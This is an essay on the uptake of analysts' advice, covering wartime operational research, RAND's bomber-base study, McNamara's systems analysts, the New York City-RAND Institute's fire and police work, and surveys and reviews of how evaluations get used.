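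This was at best a partial vindication of the section, although the Air Ministry's history treats it as a full one. In late April the German navy had ordered its U-boats to surface by day and fight aircraft with their guns, a mistake that Williams had not predicted. On 5 August they went back to staying submerged by day, and over the next three months 162 crossed the Bay with the loss of three. Williams's equation depended on the number of surfaced U-boats, which the enemy controlled, so Slessor was partly right about sums. But the sums had correctly shown that the Bay was a good place to hunt, and Slessor himself praised "strategy by slide-rule" in a 1946 foreword.

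### Saving bomber crews

Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, tended to act on his research section's findings when he had wanted an answer. He suspected that pilots who swerved to avoid anti-aircraft fire were ruining their aim and gaining nothing. He asked for an inquiry, the section agreed with him, and in May 1943 he told his groups that swerving over a heavily defended target was pointless. This fits Weiss and Bucuvalas's truth test, since the finding matched what he already believed.

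The section found it harder to persuade headquarters to take advice it did not yet want. The section had long worried that raids followed too regular a pattern, and had proposed splitting the bombers into smaller forces or sending them by two widely separated routes. Headquarters saw the merits but preferred to wait until the old tactics had clearly failed. Harris changed tactics early in 1944, after several raids with heavy losses.

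Even when Bomber Command fully agreed with the section, results did not always follow. In September 1942 the section suggested that about a quarter of lost bombers fell in flames, most likely because petrol vapour exploded in half-empty tanks. Pumping nitrogen into the tanks would prevent this. Single incendiary bullets blew up both test tanks in an experiment, which supported the theory, but the trials and discussions continued. In April 1943 Bomber Command demanded the nitrogen equipment, which got the highest priority. The first aircraft to use it flew a year later and then needed repairs, and the RAF had made little progress by the end of the war. Lack of capacity explains at least the second half of the delay better than distrust does, because the command believed its analysts by then.

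The physicist Freeman Dyson (2006), in *A Failure of Intelligence*, recalled joining the section in July 1943, at 19. In a recorded interview, he said that about 12% of the men in British bombers that were shot down managed to bale out, against about half of the Americans, and he blamed the small escape hatches on British aircraft such as the Lancaster. A friend who shared his office had discovered the problem and "fought a hopeless battle" to have the hatches enlarged.

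The official history supports much of this. Of the crew members missing from Lancasters, 11% survived as prisoners of war, compared with 17% from Stirlings and 29% from Halifaxes, the other heavy bombers. The section suggested that the RAF consider adding a hatch in the rear floor and redesign the existing hatches so that they would not jam. The history then moves on to another survey without describing any response to these suggestions.

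Dyson's claim that small hatches killed about 40% of the crews is too strong. It attributes the whole gap between British and American survival to the hatches, but the Americans flew different aircraft and flew by day. The Halifax is a better comparison because it flew the same sort of night raids as the Lancaster. On those figures, making the Lancaster as easy to leave as the Halifax could have saved at most about 18 men in every 100, and the section thought other things contributed too. The Lancaster was cramped inside, it may have broken up more readily, and men at high altitude had trouble once they took off their oxygen masks.

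An 18-point difference would still have saved many lives. Dyson blamed official indifference, and he may have been right, but changing an aircraft in mass production was slow even when headquarters demanded it. His account does not show who rejected the proposal or why. He also acknowledged the section's own mistakes. German fighters carried upward-firing guns so they could attack bombers from below without being seen. Dyson said the section should have worked this out but learned of it only after the war.

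### Counting tanks in Normandy

The British army was less welcoming to analysts than the RAF was. *Operation Research and 21 Army Group* (Copp, 1994) describes a proposed study of anti-tank guns in the Middle East that failed because the commander-in-chief was the only headquarters officer who could visit the battle area. General Montgomery is said to have replied "I observe my own battles" when the War Office's scientific adviser offered to send scientists to observe them.

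Montgomery nevertheless accepted a scientific adviser for the invasion of France. Basil Schonland, a South African physicist, took the post with the rank of brigadier and had easy access to Montgomery's chief of staff. In July 1944 two of his analysts decided on their own initiative to study the heavy bombing of Caen, and found that it had done little to help the attack that followed. Schonland was able to get their report read by taking it to the chief of staff, and it led to orders for the section to study every later operation of this kind.

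In August a German armoured attack near Mortain failed, and the RAF gave much of the credit to its rocket-firing Typhoon aircraft. Pilots claimed to have destroyed 89 tanks, along with many other vehicles. Teams from the army and the air force searched the ground for eight days, and the army team also looked from a light aircraft. They found 43 tanks and three self-propelled guns. American ground forces had destroyed 19 of the tanks, rockets had hit seven, and American bombs had disabled two. Crews had abandoned or blown up another 11, some perhaps out of fear of air attack.

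German recovery teams could have towed away some wrecks, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 89 and seven. At Falaise soon afterwards, the army analysts found that bombs or rockets had hit only 11 of 171 armoured vehicles. Aircraft did much better against lorries. Their machine guns and cannon accounted for about a third of the unarmoured vehicles lost.

The Mortain report should not have surprised the air force, whose own researchers had reported in June 1944 that an average pilot, in ideal conditions, was lucky to put his rockets inside a circle 150 yards across. It nevertheless caused outrage at the headquarters of the tactical air force. Schonland remarked that his critics needed "fairies in Normandy" to account for the missing tanks. In its official reply, the air force conceded that "the factual side of the report can itself be accepted", but rejected the data as a basis for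 changes in weapons, tactics or doctrine.

This reply accepted a finding but denied that any recommendation could follow from it. The theories described earlier suggest different explanations. Army analysts were studying the air force's work, so the two services may have disagreed about whose job that was. The finding also threatened the air force's reputation, and the army had an interest in the result because the services were arguing about how aircraft should support troops. Copp's evidence does not separate these motives, but it does show that relations improved when the air force shared in the work. Schonland negotiated an agreement on joint investigations, and the two sides produced four reports together. In one, they concluded that it would take 350 rockets to have an even chance of hitting a small gun position, which implies a chance of about 1 in 500 for each rocket if all had the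 same independent chance. In the joint reports, they recommended using Typhoons mainly for their effect on morale, but agreement among researchers did not oblige either service to change its methods.

That autumn the army's own gunners got an equally embarrassing report, which showed that many of the concentrations of shellfire in a Canadian attack had been grossly inaccurate. The senior artillery officer at First Canadian Army was keen to use the analysts, and they worked closely with his headquarters until the end of the war. Embarrassment alone therefore does not explain the air force's reaction. The air force was hearing about its failures from another service, whereas the artillery officer had welcomed the analysts into his own field.

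### Access and credit in the US Navy

American naval analysts faced the same problem of access. In the spring of 1942 Captain Wilder Baker, who was setting up an anti-submarine unit in Boston, recruited Philip Morse, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to form a research group. Baker had read a paper in which Blackett argued that scientists should work at operational headquarters. The group's members were civilians paid through a university contract. They began with reports of attacks on U-boats, but these often left out information they needed, so Morse sent some of them to naval and air bases to talk to crews and work beside the local commanders. In 1943 the group joined the Tenth Fleet, the headquarters for the American campaign against U-boats. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, commanded it himself, so the analysts worked for someone who could act on almost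 anything they found.

Morse was careful about what the group claimed. He and his colleague George Kimball defined their subject in a textbook as a way of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding the operations under their control". The analysts could take credit for that basis, but the decision belonged to the officer, who also had to weigh morale, politics and other things the analysts could not measure, and who would answer for the result. This is close to what Churchman and Schainblatt later called separate functions, except that Morse's analysts spent a lot of time learning how the officers worked.

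Such modesty probably made the group easier to trust, because a commander could take its advice without having to credit a civilian with his victory. It also makes uptake harder to study, because the official record may show only an officer's order. If analysts later claim the credit in their memoirs, readers have to rely on their word.

### Who wrote the history

Much of this history comes from the analysts themselves. The Air Ministry's history relied mainly on accounts that the research sections wrote about their own work after the war, though according to its preface, many results came from teamwork between scientists and staff officers. Blackett himself told the convoy story. A section had more reason to record advice that worked than recommendations that commanders had rightly ignored.

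Archives can show that a report came before an order, as with the wider spacing of depth charges, and they sometimes contain a written refusal, as with the air force's reply on Mortain. They seldom show what would have happened without the report. Memoirs describe motives and quarrels that are missing from the files, but they are less reliable about causes. Slessor praised slide-rule strategy in 1946 but was condemning it again ten years later. Members of the same section could also disagree. Michael Swann, one of Schonland's analysts, thought the army had not sufficiently appreciated their work, while Schonland believed it had influenced many parts of the campaign.

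Wartime also made advice unusually easy to use. Commanders badly wanted to sink U-boats, they could tell within months whether a change was helping, and they could order every squadron to adopt it at once. Few organisations in peacetime have so clear an aim or so much reason to admit that something is not working. But urgent need did not always make commanders listen. In Italy the British Eighth Army had an operational research section with no powerful sponsor, and its studies of artillery made little impression on local commanders. One of its Canadian officers finally got headquarters' attention with a report on how quickly the soil dried in the Po Valley.

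## American defence analysts after 1945, and a comparison from New York City

Many of the scientists who had advised wartime headquarters went back to their universities in 1945. The American services still wanted such advice, so they paid outside institutions to employ analysts. The Air Force had RAND, a research corporation in California, and the Army had the Operations Research Office at Johns Hopkins University. In the 1960s the Secretary of Defense built his own staff of analysts inside the Pentagon, and RAND took similar methods to New York's city government. The analysts in all four places had much the same training, but some had the standing to change the question they were given, while others lost their contract partly because they tried to.

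### RAND and the bomber bases

RAND's position was unusually secure. Szanton, a former head of RAND's New York institute, explains in *Not Well Advised* (1981), a study of advice to city governments, that RAND's designers wanted it to have reliable funding and a charter broad enough for analysts to follow a problem wherever it led.

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters in Washington, asked RAND about bases for the bombers that would carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. Most of these bombers could not fly there and back from the United States without refuelling, so the Air Force planned to operate many of them from overseas. It mainly asked where to put the bases and what they would cost.

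Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered a bomber force that could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes from overseas bases as from home in the same period, and so could match a home-based force with less than 40% of the bombers. But they added that the value of this advantage depended on the timing of the campaign. If the first few strikes decided a nuclear war, the ability to keep flying for weeks would be worth much less.

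Bases closer to Soviet targets were also closer to Soviet bombers. Suppose a surprise attack destroys a share *v* of the overseas force on the ground and leaves the home force untouched. The overseas force can then fly 2.5 × (1 − *v*) strikes for each strike by the home force, so it loses its advantage once *v* exceeds 60%. This calculation is only an illustration, since home bases were not perfectly safe either, but it shows how a comparison of costs could turn into a question of how much of each force would survive an attack.

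In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered each base's distance from its targets, its supplies, the best places to enter Soviet defences and the points where an attack on it might begin. They then worked out how these distances jointly affected costs and bomber losses, including losses on the ground. They concluded that the overseas bases from which bombers operated were too vulnerable, and that it would be better to keep the bombers in the United States and have them stop overseas only briefly, to refuel.

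The analysts spent a long time explaining this in person. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, had asked them in 1952 to speed up the work. After finishing the first phase in 1953, they briefed it "extensively throughout the Air Staff" and at various commands, according to RAND. Many of the officers who mattered had therefore heard the argument, and had a chance to criticise it, well before the full report came out in April 1954.

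By then the Air Force had programmed ground refuelling for more of its bombers, but how much of this was due to RAND is less certain. Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, was already buying tanker aircraft to refuel them in flight, and as the tanker fleet grew it came to depend on this more than on the overseas stops that RAND had favoured. Historians have therefore questioned whether the study changed the Air Force's direction or mainly supplied a good argument for a change already under way. RAND also had a reason to present the study favourably, because it was a case history in the course RAND designed for decision-makers, the lectures from which are collected in Quade (2000), *Analysis for military decisions*.

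The analysts acknowledged that their advice might soon be out of date. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), Wohlstetter and Hoffman warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a ballistic missile that arrived with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade.

### The Army's quarrel with Ellis Johnson

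The Operations Research Office had a less patient client, the Army, and a more difficult director, the physicist Ellis Johnson, who ran it from its foundation in 1948. Early on, new staff waited six months to a year for security clearance. According to *Operations Research Office/RAC*, a history by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, Johnson took "the personal risk" of clearing people himself. The Army commended this in March 1950, but its enthusiasm cooled as he expanded the office.

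The Korean War, which began that June, gave the analysts access that many of their wartime predecessors had lacked. Johnson sent teams to the theatre, where they studied air support, infantry weapons and propaganda. The Dupuy Institute's *Historians and the Early Era of U.S. Army Operations Research* (2019) notes that the office also hired as a consultant S. L. A. Marshall, a controversial military historian known for interviewing soldiers soon after combat.

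The Army accepted some unusual subjects. In 1951 it asked the office to study racially segregated and integrated units, a project known as Clear, and the researchers recommended integration. The Army integrated its units, but General Matthew Ridgway, the commander in the Far East, had asked permission to do so before the researchers reported. The study probably made the decision easier to defend and extend, rather than causing it.

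The Army was slower to act on a finding about rifles. In 1952 Norman Hitchman, one of the office's analysts, concluded that infantrymen seldom hit anything beyond about 300 yards, so a lighter weapon with less powerful ammunition would serve them better. In 1957 the Army chose the M14, a heavy rifle with powerful ammunition. It moved to a light rifle in the 1960s, after other people had developed one and the Vietnam War had made the M14's disadvantages harder to ignore. Someone assessing the finding's influence in 1957 would have recorded that the Army rejected it, but by 1967 an assessor might have given Hitchman too much credit for the change.

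The trouble over scope came from subjects the office chose for itself. Charles Shrader's history of Army operations research, which the Dupuy Institute quotes, lists the soldiers' continued distrust of analysts, doubts about whether studies were timely and relevant, and "the ever-expanding scope of ORO interests". Shrader ranks Johnson's "irascible personality" above all of these. In August 1961 the Army cancelled its contract with Johns Hopkins and replaced the office with the new Research Analysis Corporation.

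This looks like good evidence that the dispute was over scope, because the Army continued to buy operational research after it got rid of the people who had insisted on choosing the topics. But the Army changed the director and the institution together, so we can't tell whether a more tactful man could have kept the same freedom. Wohlstetter's team had also gone well beyond its original question, but the head of the Air Force took an interest and the team stayed on a subject the Air Staff had raised. RAND later described its arrangement with the Air Force as a "partnership of trust" that gave it wide access and latitude in defining studies, whereas the Army seems never to have trusted Johnson in that way.

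### Analysts with the Secretary's ear

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, wanted analysis more than any service chief had. He was responsible for a budget that the Army, Navy and Air Force had each tended to plan separately, and he needed a way to compare their proposals. Alain Enthoven, an economist who had worked at RAND, became his deputy comptroller for systems analysis in 1961. The job became an assistant secretary's post in July 1965, according to the interviewer's introduction to *Oral History Transcript* (Enthoven, 1968).

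Much of the office's influence came from a change in what the services had to submit. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* describes a standard format for decisions on weapons and forces. A service set out the programme already approved, any revision it preferred, the recommendation of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services) and other alternatives. It then forecast the forces each would produce. Because the service had to show its second choice, McNamara's staff had the material to argue for that choice.

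The method still depended on judgements that analysts could not calculate. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on nuclear strategy, which draws on the book Enthoven wrote with his colleague K. Wayne Smith, explains that officials thought American nuclear forces sufficient if they could destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Analysts could estimate how many warheads this would take, and could show that beyond some point extra warheads destroyed little more. But the percentages were the Secretary's judgement, and they largely determined the size of the force.

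Many officers thought that civilians were now taking military decisions. As they saw it, the analysts chose the assumptions and the measure of success, then recommended an option to a Secretary who usually agreed, so their advice was in effect the decision. The officers also objected that the analysts had no responsibility for the men who would fight with the result, and could easily undervalue things like morale that were difficult to count. General Thomas White, a retired head of the Air Force, complained in 1963 about overconfident young professors and mathematicians who had not seen enough of the world to judge America's enemies.

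Enthoven and Smith, in *How much is enough?* (1971), replied that the decisions belonged to the Secretary in any case. He could not make them well if all his information came from services competing for money, because an officer who had spent his career in bombers would find it hard to be neutral about them. Combat experience did not settle most of the questions either, since nobody had fought a nuclear war and pilots did not learn from flying how many aircraft the country should buy. They also argued that explicit analysis protected the military, because officers could find and attack a bad assumption in it more easily than in a superior's intuition. Time's review of the book, *Too Little McNamara?*, said they made a strong case for McNamara. His critics by then ranged from the journalist David Halberstam to Curtis LeMay, another former head of the Air Force.

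Both sides had a point. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but only if the challenger has enough staff and time and the decision-maker will listen. Even if a general showed that one number was wrong, the office he was challenging might have chosen the other 50.

Vietnam strained the relationship further. In January 1967 the office began circulating a regular report on the war, although it had little formal role in planning it. Its analysts found that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore limit its losses by fighting less. The military's strategy assumed that sending more American troops would wear the enemy down, but the finding meant that this would not necessarily happen. The Joint Chiefs complained that the reports were misleading and tried to restrict their circulation, but the civilian leadership let them continue. Enthoven and Smith thought that the war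 had suffered from too little independent analysis. The Joint Chiefs thought that analysts hired to examine budgets were second-guessing commanders in the field. The finding also threatened the reputation of the people running the war, so self-interest may have contributed to the objections.

McNamara left in 1968 and Enthoven in 1969. Melvin Laird, the next administration's Secretary of Defense, gave the services back the lead in proposing forces and used the office mainly to review their proposals. The analysts were as competent as before, but their influence had depended on one powerful client, McNamara, and the services had only needed to wait for him to leave.

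### The same institute, two city departments

By then RAND had begun work for another reforming client, Mayor John Lindsay of New York. In late 1967 he and his budget director, Frederick Hayes, asked it to help improve the city's agencies. The New York City-RAND Institute followed in 1969, with a budget of about $2.5 million a year. Szanton says that almost none of its first 40 or so analysts had worked for a city, and that their average age was under 30. They studied the fire and police departments at about the same time, under the same mayor.

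Alarms to the fire department had more than tripled in five years, and it could not afford many more firefighters. The mayor's office required it to work with RAND, but a new fire chief took an active part in choosing the topics and assigned his officers to help. The analysts spent much of their time in fire houses and dispatching centres, much as an embedded evaluator would.

The analysts were also lucky. Their leader, a chemical engineer, knew that tiny amounts of certain long-chain polymers reduce turbulence in water. Adding them to the water in a fire hose made it flow faster and travel further. The mayor had his photograph taken at the demonstrations, and the firefighters' union realised that its members could use smaller, lighter hoses. The polymer work had very little to do with operational research, but it gave the analysts time for less spectacular work.

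One such study concerned dispatchers, who were taking too long to decide which fire engines to send on busy nights. The department wanted a computer, but after months of watching the dispatchers, the analysts proposed splitting the busiest boroughs between two dispatchers instead. Some of the department's officers resisted for two years, until one persistent researcher had tested and adapted the scheme enough to persuade them. According to Szanton, the scheme worked well.

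The main project was a computer simulation of fires and fire engines. The usual response to an alarm was three pumpers and two ladder trucks, but many alarms were false. The simulation suggested that sending fewer vehicles to alarms unlikely to be serious would improve protection across the city, because more crews would be free for real fires. People had often proposed this before, but the analysts were able to show officers, without first trying it in practice, that it was probably safe.

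The police commissioner accepted a contract whose topics mostly reflected the interests of the city's Budget Bureau. No senior officer guided the analysts, and some units refused to cooperate. The topics were also more dangerous to the department. A study of complaints against officers came soon after a bitter fight over a civilian review board, and a proposal to reorganise the detectives touched on one of the worst rivalries in the force. After a year and a half, the commissioner declined to renew the contract and refused to say why.

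In 1970 a new commissioner with a reputation as a reformer took over. He did not bring the analysts back at first, but he began using the studies they had left behind. He reorganised the detective division for the first time in 50 years, along the lines RAND had proposed, and changed how the department handled complaints. The institute returned in 1972 and hired a retired senior police official to help. But relations with ordinary officers remained distant, and few further changes followed.

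The police had adopted at least one proposal from outsiders. In 1964 the Vera Institute of Justice, a small New York organisation, proposed that police issue a summons to some people accused of minor offences instead of holding them for court. The commissioner at the time refused, but reluctantly allowed a trial in one precinct after Vera got an important judge to press him and prepared to try the idea with a suburban force. Vera supplied money, staff and management, and later appears to have arranged for the commissioner to give a speech claiming credit for the results. The police issued 67 such summonses in the year before the trial and more than 32,000 in 1971.

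### When the client changed, or could not act

Experience at other city agencies suggests that advice may not be carried out even when a department wants it. The institute produced more than 60 studies for the health administration over three years, at a cost of about $1.75 million. In one, the analysts concluded that the city had spare hospital capacity and did not need the new hospitals it was planning. Szanton thought they were right, but political pressure to build was too strong. The health department adopted the analysts' proposals on lead poisoning in children as its own, but the city did nothing because of the cost.

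The welfare agency refused RAND's help in 1968 because the analysts had no relevant experience and might really be working for the mayor. Three years later it appointed a deputy administrator who had used RAND's analysts successfully at the housing agency. He built up a competent research staff, which, along with RAND, produced studies that helped the agency predict its caseload. But the agency had so little control over the number of people needing welfare that the research had little immediate effect.

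RAND's work on housing resembled the bomber study in that the analysts changed the question. Officials wanted to know how to build subsidised housing faster, but the analysts decided that saving existing buildings mattered more. Rent control often left landlords with too little income to maintain their buildings, so the analysts proposed higher rents, with help for poor tenants. Ira Lowry, who led the work, called the effort to persuade officials "a long, hard, selling job". The analysts had a committed ally in the housing agency, and the rent law was due to expire, which forced the city to make a decision. In June 1970 the city council passed a reform modelled closely on the proposal. One sceptical official said that RAND had not invented the idea and that the mayor already liked it, but that nobody had made the case so thoroughly before.

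Four days later the city comptroller, Abraham Beame, a political opponent of the mayor, stopped payment on all the city's consulting contracts. The council resented the administration's refusal to share its consultants' work during the rent debate, and city unions disliked the consultants too. Like McNamara's analysts, the institute had inherited its sponsor's enemies. It survived on a smaller scale, and the fire department fought to keep it, but RAND closed it in 1975, after Beame had become mayor.

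### The dispute over the fire models

The fire project spread beyond New York. RAND's *Performing Policy Analysis for Municipal Agencies* describes seven and a half years of work with the department, followed by a federally sponsored effort to do similar studies for emergency services across the country. In 1978 Jan Chaiken, one of the modellers, published an article on how agencies had adopted these methods.

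Some critics thought the adoption itself was the problem. During the 1970s New York closed or moved fire companies, including some in poor districts where fires were increasing. Rodrick and Deborah Wallace (1980), in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models*, wrote that the publication of Chaiken's article "raises serious questions of professional responsibility and competence". In the title of an earlier pamphlet, they had blamed pseudoscience for the collapse of the city's fire service.

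The modellers' measure of success was an obvious weakness. In a 1975 article quoted by UFOA, the fire officers' union, they explained that they judged policies by how quickly fire companies arrived. They presumed that faster arrival would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". That presumption is reasonable if everything else stays the same, but it helps much less in deciding how many minutes in one district are worth a closed fire house in another.

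Averages can cause trouble as well. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, two of the modellers, had shown in 1973 that the average distance to a fire is roughly proportional to

√(area ÷ number of companies free to respond)

Suppose a district has 12 fire companies, three of which are usually out at fires. Closing two reduces the number free from nine to seven, which lengthens the average trip by a factor of √(9/7), or about 13%. On a bad night, when eight companies are out, the closures leave two free instead of four, and the average trip is 41% longer. A planner who looked only at the usual night would badly underestimate the harm on the nights when the most buildings burn. The formula allows for busy companies, so the mistake would be in the numbers put into it.

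In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (1980), Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues objected that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years, and that these were not really about Chaiken's paper. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since the Wallaces were campaigning on the issue and the four respondents, two still at RAND and two at Columbia University, were defending their own work.

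In *The Fires*, Joe Flood later blamed the losses partly on decisions that the fire chief, John O'Hagan, had made using faulty information from RAND. Wolfe, in *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, calls Flood's facts false or misleading and his thesis unsupportable. Verso's *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* alleges that the White House adviser Daniel Patrick Moynihan used the institute's fire data to support a policy of "benign neglect" in 1970. If so, the fault lay in how he used the data, and the models could have been sound.

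It is hard to say how much damage the closures did, because landlords were abandoning buildings in the same districts and arson was common. The city was also running out of money and might have closed fire houses without any model, perhaps in worse places. But the dispute makes the fire department a less certain example of success. Szanton, writing a year after the exchange, judged the results clearly beneficial, though much of his evidence was that the department had used the work and wanted more.

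### What such contrasts can separate

The fire and police departments had the same institute and the same mayor, so neither RAND's reputation nor the mayor's support can explain why they received its work differently. But the fire department also had an interested chief, a workload it could not sustain, and goals that were fairly easy to measure, while the police had an unwilling commissioner and studies that threatened powerful officers. Explanations based on demand, trust or interest would all predict this result, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

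Some narrower comparisons do better.

| Comparison | What stayed roughly the same | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's police studies before and after 1970 | The research on detectives and complaints | The commissioner, and public pressure for reform |
| RAND and Vera at the police department | The department | The proposal, the commissioner, the funding, and who took credit |
| RAND at the welfare agency before and after 1971 | The agency and the institute | The deputy administrator, and the agency's own research staff |

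The detective study is the most useful example. The study itself did not change, so its quality cannot explain why one commissioner ignored it and the next acted on it. The new commissioner may have trusted RAND more, wanted the answer more, or had less to lose from a reorganisation. He also arrived during a corruption scandal, which may have made change easier for anyone in his position.

Comparisons like this are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. Szanton used one to challenge the belief that cities ignored academics because academics were impractical. Management consultants and research firms, whose income depended on pleasing clients, often failed with cities too, while universities seemed to do better with businesses and federal agencies. He concluded that city governments were bad at using advice from anyone. But businesses and federal agencies also asked for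 different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference. Federal officials, for example, commissioned more surveys and descriptions, which are easier to do well and threaten fewer people than a plan to reorganise the detectives.

The people who recorded these cases had usually taken part in them. Szanton published an account of the institute through RAND, *Analysis and Urban Government* (1972), and described his later book as "partial in coverage and crude in method". Willing chiefs were not assigned to departments at random, and no mayor or general had any reason to arrange a test that varied only the adviser.

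## What officials and managers say in surveys

Most of the evidence so far comes from participants' accounts of single organisations. Surveys cover far more people. Since the 1970s, researchers have asked thousands of officials, head teachers and clinic directors what makes them use a study. The answers have been fairly consistent, but it is less certain how much they explain.

### Officials who rated real studies

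For *Social science research and decision-making*, Weiss and Bucuvalas (1980) interviewed 155 mental health officials, gave them summaries of real studies, and asked them to rate each study's qualities and usefulness. This is a better test than asking officials directly what they value in research, because they will probably say sound methods. Researchers can use the ratings to see which qualities go with high usefulness scores, including some that officials would not think to mention or would rather not admit to valuing.

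The truth and utility tests came from these ratings. Asking people directly would probably have missed part of the truth test, since few would say they prefer studies that agree with them.

The researchers also interviewed 100 social scientists. Weiss and Weiss (1981), in *Social scientists and decision makers look at the usefulness of mental health research*, reported that these social scientists expected officials to judge research differently than they did, but the two groups judged it in much the same ways. This fits poorly with Caplan's idea of two communities, although officials in mental health may have had more in common with researchers than other officials did.

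Officials could give a high rating without anyone losing a budget, and no colleague was there to object. Unclear demand was not a problem in the interview either, because the researchers showed each official the study and asked for an opinion. The ratings therefore show how officials judge research once they are considering it, which they might never do in their ordinary work.

### What the reviews found

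Bradley Cousins and Kenneth Leithwood, two education researchers in Ontario, looked for every empirical study of evaluation use from 1971 to 1985. *Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization* covers the 65 they found, mostly from schools, mental health centres and social services. In 35, researchers looked back at past evaluations, relying mainly on people's memories. Nine followed evaluations over time. In the other 21, people responded to situations or reports, usually ones the researchers had made up.

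People made more use of evaluations that addressed their own problems or that they had helped to carry out. Use was also greater when they communicated regularly with the evaluator. Most of the studies that looked at the content of the findings reported that people accepted what they expected to hear and tended to ignore the rest, though two reported the opposite. More sophisticated methods increased use in some studies and reduced it in others. Four studies found that evaluations by insiders were used more than those by outsiders, and three found no difference.

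Cousins and Leithwood ranked 12 factors with an index, which amounts to this:

index = number of studies × share of tests that found a link with use

For example, 27 studies examined the quality of the evaluation, and 69 of their 91 tests found a link, so the index for quality is 27 × 69/91, or 20.5. Six of the factors appear below.

| Factor | Studies | Tests that found a link | Index | Rank out of 12 |
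|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evaluation | 27 | 69 of 91 (76%) | 20.5 | 1 |
| Users' commitment to evaluation | 15 | 33 of 35 (94%) | 14.1 | 4 |
| Relevance to users' needs | 18 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13.2 | 5 |
| Political climate | 10 | 27 of 27 (100%) | 10.0 | 7 |
| Credibility | 17 | 18 of 45 (40%) | 6.8 | 11 |
| Timeliness | 8 | 7 of 11 (64%) | 5.1 | 12 |

Political climate includes budget fights, rivalries and staff who feel threatened. Every test of it found a link to the use of findings, but it ranks only seventh because few studies looked at it. Timeliness ranks last partly for the same reason. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on which factors researchers chose to study.

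The percentages are not a reliable guide either, because case-study writers seldom list every factor that made no difference, while experimenters normally report the tests that failed. About half the tests of credibility came from experiments, which may be one reason credibility did so badly.

Johnson, Greenseid and colleagues (2009), in *Research on evaluation use*, applied the same framework to 41 studies from 1986 to 2005 that met a minimum quality standard. They added a category for the involvement of stakeholders (people with an interest in the evaluation or its results) and concluded that contact between evaluators and their clients was critical to meaningful use.

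Research on policymaking has produced a similar list. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) examined 145 studies, mainly on health, and counted how many mentioned each factor as an obstacle to using evidence and how many as a help.

| Factor | Studies naming it as an obstacle | Studies naming it as a help |
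|---|---|---|
| Access to research | 63 | 65 |
| Clarity, relevance and reliability of findings | 54 | 46 |
| Timing and opportunity | 42 | 24 |
| Policymakers' research skills | 26 | 22 |
| Costs | 25 | 11 |
| Collaboration | 8 | 49 |

Only eight studies mention a lack of collaboration as an obstacle, which is odd if working together helps as much as people say. Perhaps people remember a researcher they worked with and liked, but have no reason to think about one they never met.

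More recent reviews have mostly rearranged these lists. *Mapping Evaluation Use* (Searle, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) sorts the factors in 47 newer studies into five groups: resources, stakeholder characteristics, evaluation characteristics, evaluator characteristics, and the social and political environment. *Facilitating collaboration between public health researchers and policymakers*, a 2026 review, lists conflicting goals and timetables among the barriers and early involvement among the remedies.

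The reviews are not independent, which makes this agreement less impressive. Johnson and colleagues began with the 1986 framework, and Searle and colleagues built on two earlier reviews. Oliver and colleagues adapted the search terms of a 2002 review led by Innvar, and coded studies against a preset list of factors, which they extended as they went. Thirteen of their 145 studies were themselves reviews, so they may have counted some of the original research twice. They were also uneasy about how similar the answers were, since one would expect a health ministry in a poor country to face different obstacles from a criminal justice department in a rich one. They suspected that researchers kept getting the same answers partly because they kept using the same methods.

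### Demand, distrust and scope

Five factors come up repeatedly in this literature, and each has an obvious connection with at least one of the three explanations.

| What users say helps | Explanation it seems to support | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Unclear demand | The finding was relevant but unwelcome |
| Timeliness | Unclear demand | The organisation was too short of staff to respond in time |
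| Credibility | Distrust | The methods really were poor |
| Contact with the analyst | Distrust or unclear demand | Analysts spend more time with people who already like their work |
| Involvement in the study | All three | People who intend to use a study are keener to join it |

Unclear demand is the best-supported explanation for why findings go unused. In *Improving maternal and child health policymaking processes in Nigeria*, officials said that research might not answer their specific questions and that donors set its priorities. A ministry may also reasonably think that it, rather than a donor, should decide what to study in its own hospitals.

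The evidence on distrust is harder to interpret. Innvar's 2002 review of 24 studies listed mutual mistrust between scientists and policymakers among the main barriers, along with struggles over power and budgets. Neither is among the five most common barriers in the 2014 review, but this is weak evidence that trust had improved, because the later review covered a wider range of studies and put the reliability of findings in the same category as their clarity and relevance. It would therefore have counted officials who didn't believe a finding together with those who thought it irrelevant to their problem.

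Disputes over scope rarely come up, probably because researchers seldom ask about them. Neither the 12 factors in the 1986 framework nor the 2014 list includes whether the outsider was entitled to raise the question. Some complaints about scope may be recorded under other names. Two of the studies that Cousins and Leithwood reviewed found that people made less use of an evaluation when they thought it had collected inappropriate data. The reviewers classed this as a credibility problem, but some of these people may have objected to the evaluator's choice of subject rather than the quality of the data. The 2026 review mentions unclear roles, which is closer, though roles can be unclear without anyone disputing them.

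### Reasons that people are willing to give

Surveys are especially weak on reasons that are embarrassing to admit. Vested interests and pressure groups appear as a barrier in only three of the 145 studies in the 2014 review, although they seem to have mattered a lot in New York's police department and housing politics. Interests may matter less in health policy. But it is also harder for an official to tell an interviewer that his deputy would have lost her job because of a report than to complain that the report came too late, which offends no one in his office.

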